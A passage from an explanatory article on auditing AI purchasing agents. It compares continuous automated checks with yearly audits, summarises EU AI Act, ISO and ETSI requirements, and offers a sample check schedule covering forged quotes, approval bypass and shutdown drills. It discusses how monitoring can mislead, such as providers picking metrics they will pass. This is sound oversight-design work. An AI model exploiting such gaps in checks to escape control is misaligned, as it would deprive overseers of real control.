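Teuscher reports that the new process reduced time and cost, but gives no measured comparison with the old one. The study is one participant's account, and Teuscher had previously worked for a company that sells compliance software. Teuscher also didn't measure whether services became more secure or whether the automated checks found faults sooner. The study is decent evidence that a well-prepared provider can collect evidence this way with few staff, but it doesn't show how much an auditor should trust the results.

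### A continuous cycle and a yearly visit

The European standards body ETSI has a specification written for AI systems, TS 104 008. It describes "continuous auditing based conformity assessment", which works as follows according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*:

1. The provider collects the requirements that apply to the system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
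2. It turns them into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can track.
3. A date or an event starts an assessment. The event might be a model update, a change in the data or unusual performance.
4. Software gathers evidence, such as logs and test results, and compares it with the thresholds.
5. The system's conformity status changes to reflect the results, with links to the evidence.
6. The provider fixes any problems, and the next cycle measures whether the fixes worked.

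Named owners are responsible for reducing each system's risks. The provider can judge the results itself or give an outside auditor access to them, including through a software interface.

The second step needs the most scrutiny. If the provider measures fairness by how quickly staff answer suppliers' complaints, the status could stay green all year while the agent treats suppliers unfairly. An auditor who receives only the results can't detect this, so she should first compare each metric with the requirement it is meant to measure.

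ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which the organisation manages its use of AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found the management system in order, but not that a particular agent stayed within its limits on a particular day.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems, including the competence of their auditors. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certification bodies, under which a certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors visit at least once a year until renewal, which requires a fuller audit.

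Continuous monitoring and periodic audits find different problems. If an agent's nightly check stops in February, a continuous system should show the missing data the next day. An ISO auditor who visits in November may find the gap nine months late, but she can ask why nobody acted on it, who was responsible, and whether management had cut the team that used to read the alerts.

### What the laws and the White House accord require

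The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. An agent that screens job applicants would generally be high-risk, but one that orders office equipment probably wouldn't be.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If an auditor visits only once a year, half the year's logs may be gone. The firm should keep logs longer where privacy law allows it, or have the auditor collect the ones she needs every few months.

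Article 17 requires the provider to have a documented quality management system. Among other things, the system must cover risk management, incident reporting, staff responsibilities, and testing before, during and after development, including how often the provider tests. The Act lets the provider set that frequency, so an auditor can check whether the provider followed its own schedule but has to judge whether the schedule was reasonable.

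Article 43 of the Act also requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, although changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does this assessment without an outside auditor.

These duties apply later than the EU first planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The human oversight duty in Article 14 follows the same timetable.

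Two California bills, as drafted in 2025, deal with auditors more directly. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct to that agency. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies that certify AI developers. Enrolment would make auditors easier to trace but wouldn't show that they are competent, and approved certifiers could still compete for customers by being lenient.

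Bills can change a lot before they become law, so anyone relying on these two, or on Illinois's SB 315, should check the current text to see whom it binds, who may carry out an audit and who receives the report. A duty on the company that develops a model may not apply to a firm that only uses the model in an agent.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord could still be useful, because a customer can now ask a signatory who its auditor is, what that auditor may examine, and when the board last discussed the findings. It puts no duty on an ordinary firm that runs a purchasing agent.

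### Whether continuous checking is better

The best argument for continuous checking is that periodic reports become outdated. If a firm makes 600 changes a year to its agents, a customer who reads the December report in June is relying on a description that is about 300 changes out of date. Under FedRAMP's older rules, providers could go up to a year without maintaining their certification documents, which FedRAMP now describes as a terrible experience for customers.

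Critics can object that continuous checking favors whatever is easy to measure. A nightly script can check whether the approval step is switched on, but not whether the approvers read what they approve. Managers who see 200 green results each morning may conclude that the agent is safe and postpone the interviews. The provider also usually chooses the metrics, so it has a reason to choose ones it will pass.

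Running many checks can also hide the few results that matter. If 200 nightly checks each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, staff will receive about two false alarms a night, or 730 a year, and may start to dismiss alerts out of habit. Reporting more often doesn't make a provider's reports on itself more independent, even if it produces one every three days, or about 120 a year.

The case for continuous checking seems much stronger for permissions, credentials and spending limits, because they can change overnight and a script can check them directly. Going back to a yearly review wouldn't make it easier to judge whether approvers understand their work. The critics' point is a good reason to protect the slower human checks, for example by giving each one a due date and showing it in red on the same dashboard when it is overdue.

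Nobody seems to have tested whether continuous checks or yearly audits find more failures in AI agents. Researchers could plant the same faults at firms that use each method, then compare how many each group finds and how quickly. They would need to include faults such as a manager pressuring approvers, because a trial with only wrong settings would favour continuous checks.

### One year of checks for a purchasing agent

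The schedule below is an example for a firm whose procurement agent, like Koch's, needs a person to approve any order above €5,000. A firm should adjust it to its own risks.

| Check | Evidence | Who writes it | How often | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent matches its approved version | Hashes of the model settings, instructions and tools | Deployment system | Nightly | Head of IT security |
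| Credentials expire within an hour | Issue and expiry times, refused requests | Authorization server | Nightly | Head of IT security |
| Orders follow the vendor and approval rules | Orders, vendor list history, grants | Purchasing system and authorization server | Nightly | Head of procurement |
| The agent can't reach forbidden systems | Trial connections | A server outside the agent team's control | Weekly, and after network changes | Head of IT security |
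| Nobody has split orders to avoid approval | Totals for each vendor | Purchasing system | Weekly | Head of procurement |
| The agent's log is complete | Log compared with vendors' order confirmations | Harness and vendors | Monthly | Finance controller |
| The agent rejects forged quotes and accepts genuine ones | Final state of a test purchasing system | Test system | A small set weekly; the full set every quarter and after a new model, tool or instruction | A tester outside the agent's team |
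| The agent needs its permissions | List of permissions and their use, interviews | Authorization server and auditor | Quarterly, and for each new permission | Head of procurement |
| Human approval is real | Planted orders, timings, interviews | Authorization server and auditor | Quarterly, on unannounced dates | Internal auditor |
| New vendors are genuine | A sample of additions, with company records | Public company register and auditor | Quarterly | Internal auditor |
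| Shutdown stops everything | Drill results, running programs, trial logins | Servers and auditor | Every six months | Head of operations |
| The automated checks work | Planted faults, list of agents covered | Auditor | Every six months | Outside auditor |
| Staff can handle an incident | Live drill, including a notice to a vendor | Auditor | Yearly, and after an incident | A director outside the agent's team |
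| The model supplier is acceptable | The supplier's original audit report | The supplier's auditor | Yearly, and when the service changes | Head of IT security |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Results of all the other checks | The people who judged them | Yearly, and when the agent gains a new power | A director with authority over the budget |

The people who judge the technical checks need to see only failures, missing results and a summary that shows whether the same problem keeps coming back. If the firm holds an AIUC-1 certificate, someone should also compare the schedule with the standard's quarterly updates.

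If the quarterly checks take three working days each time, the half-yearly ones two days and the yearly ones four, they add up to 20 days a year. In January, the firm should set aside those days for the year. Otherwise, it will probably drop the interviews and drills first in a busy month, while the nightly scripts keep running.

The schedule also has to allow for changes. Suppose that in May the firm wants the agent to pay invoices as well as place orders. It shouldn't wait for the quarterly checks in July. Before switching on the payment tool, it should test the agent with forged invoices, set a limit at the bank, and ask the approvers how many more requests they can handle. It also needs a new nightly check that compares payments with the bank's records. The director then has to decide whether to accept the new risk, because her January decision covered only an agent that placed orders.
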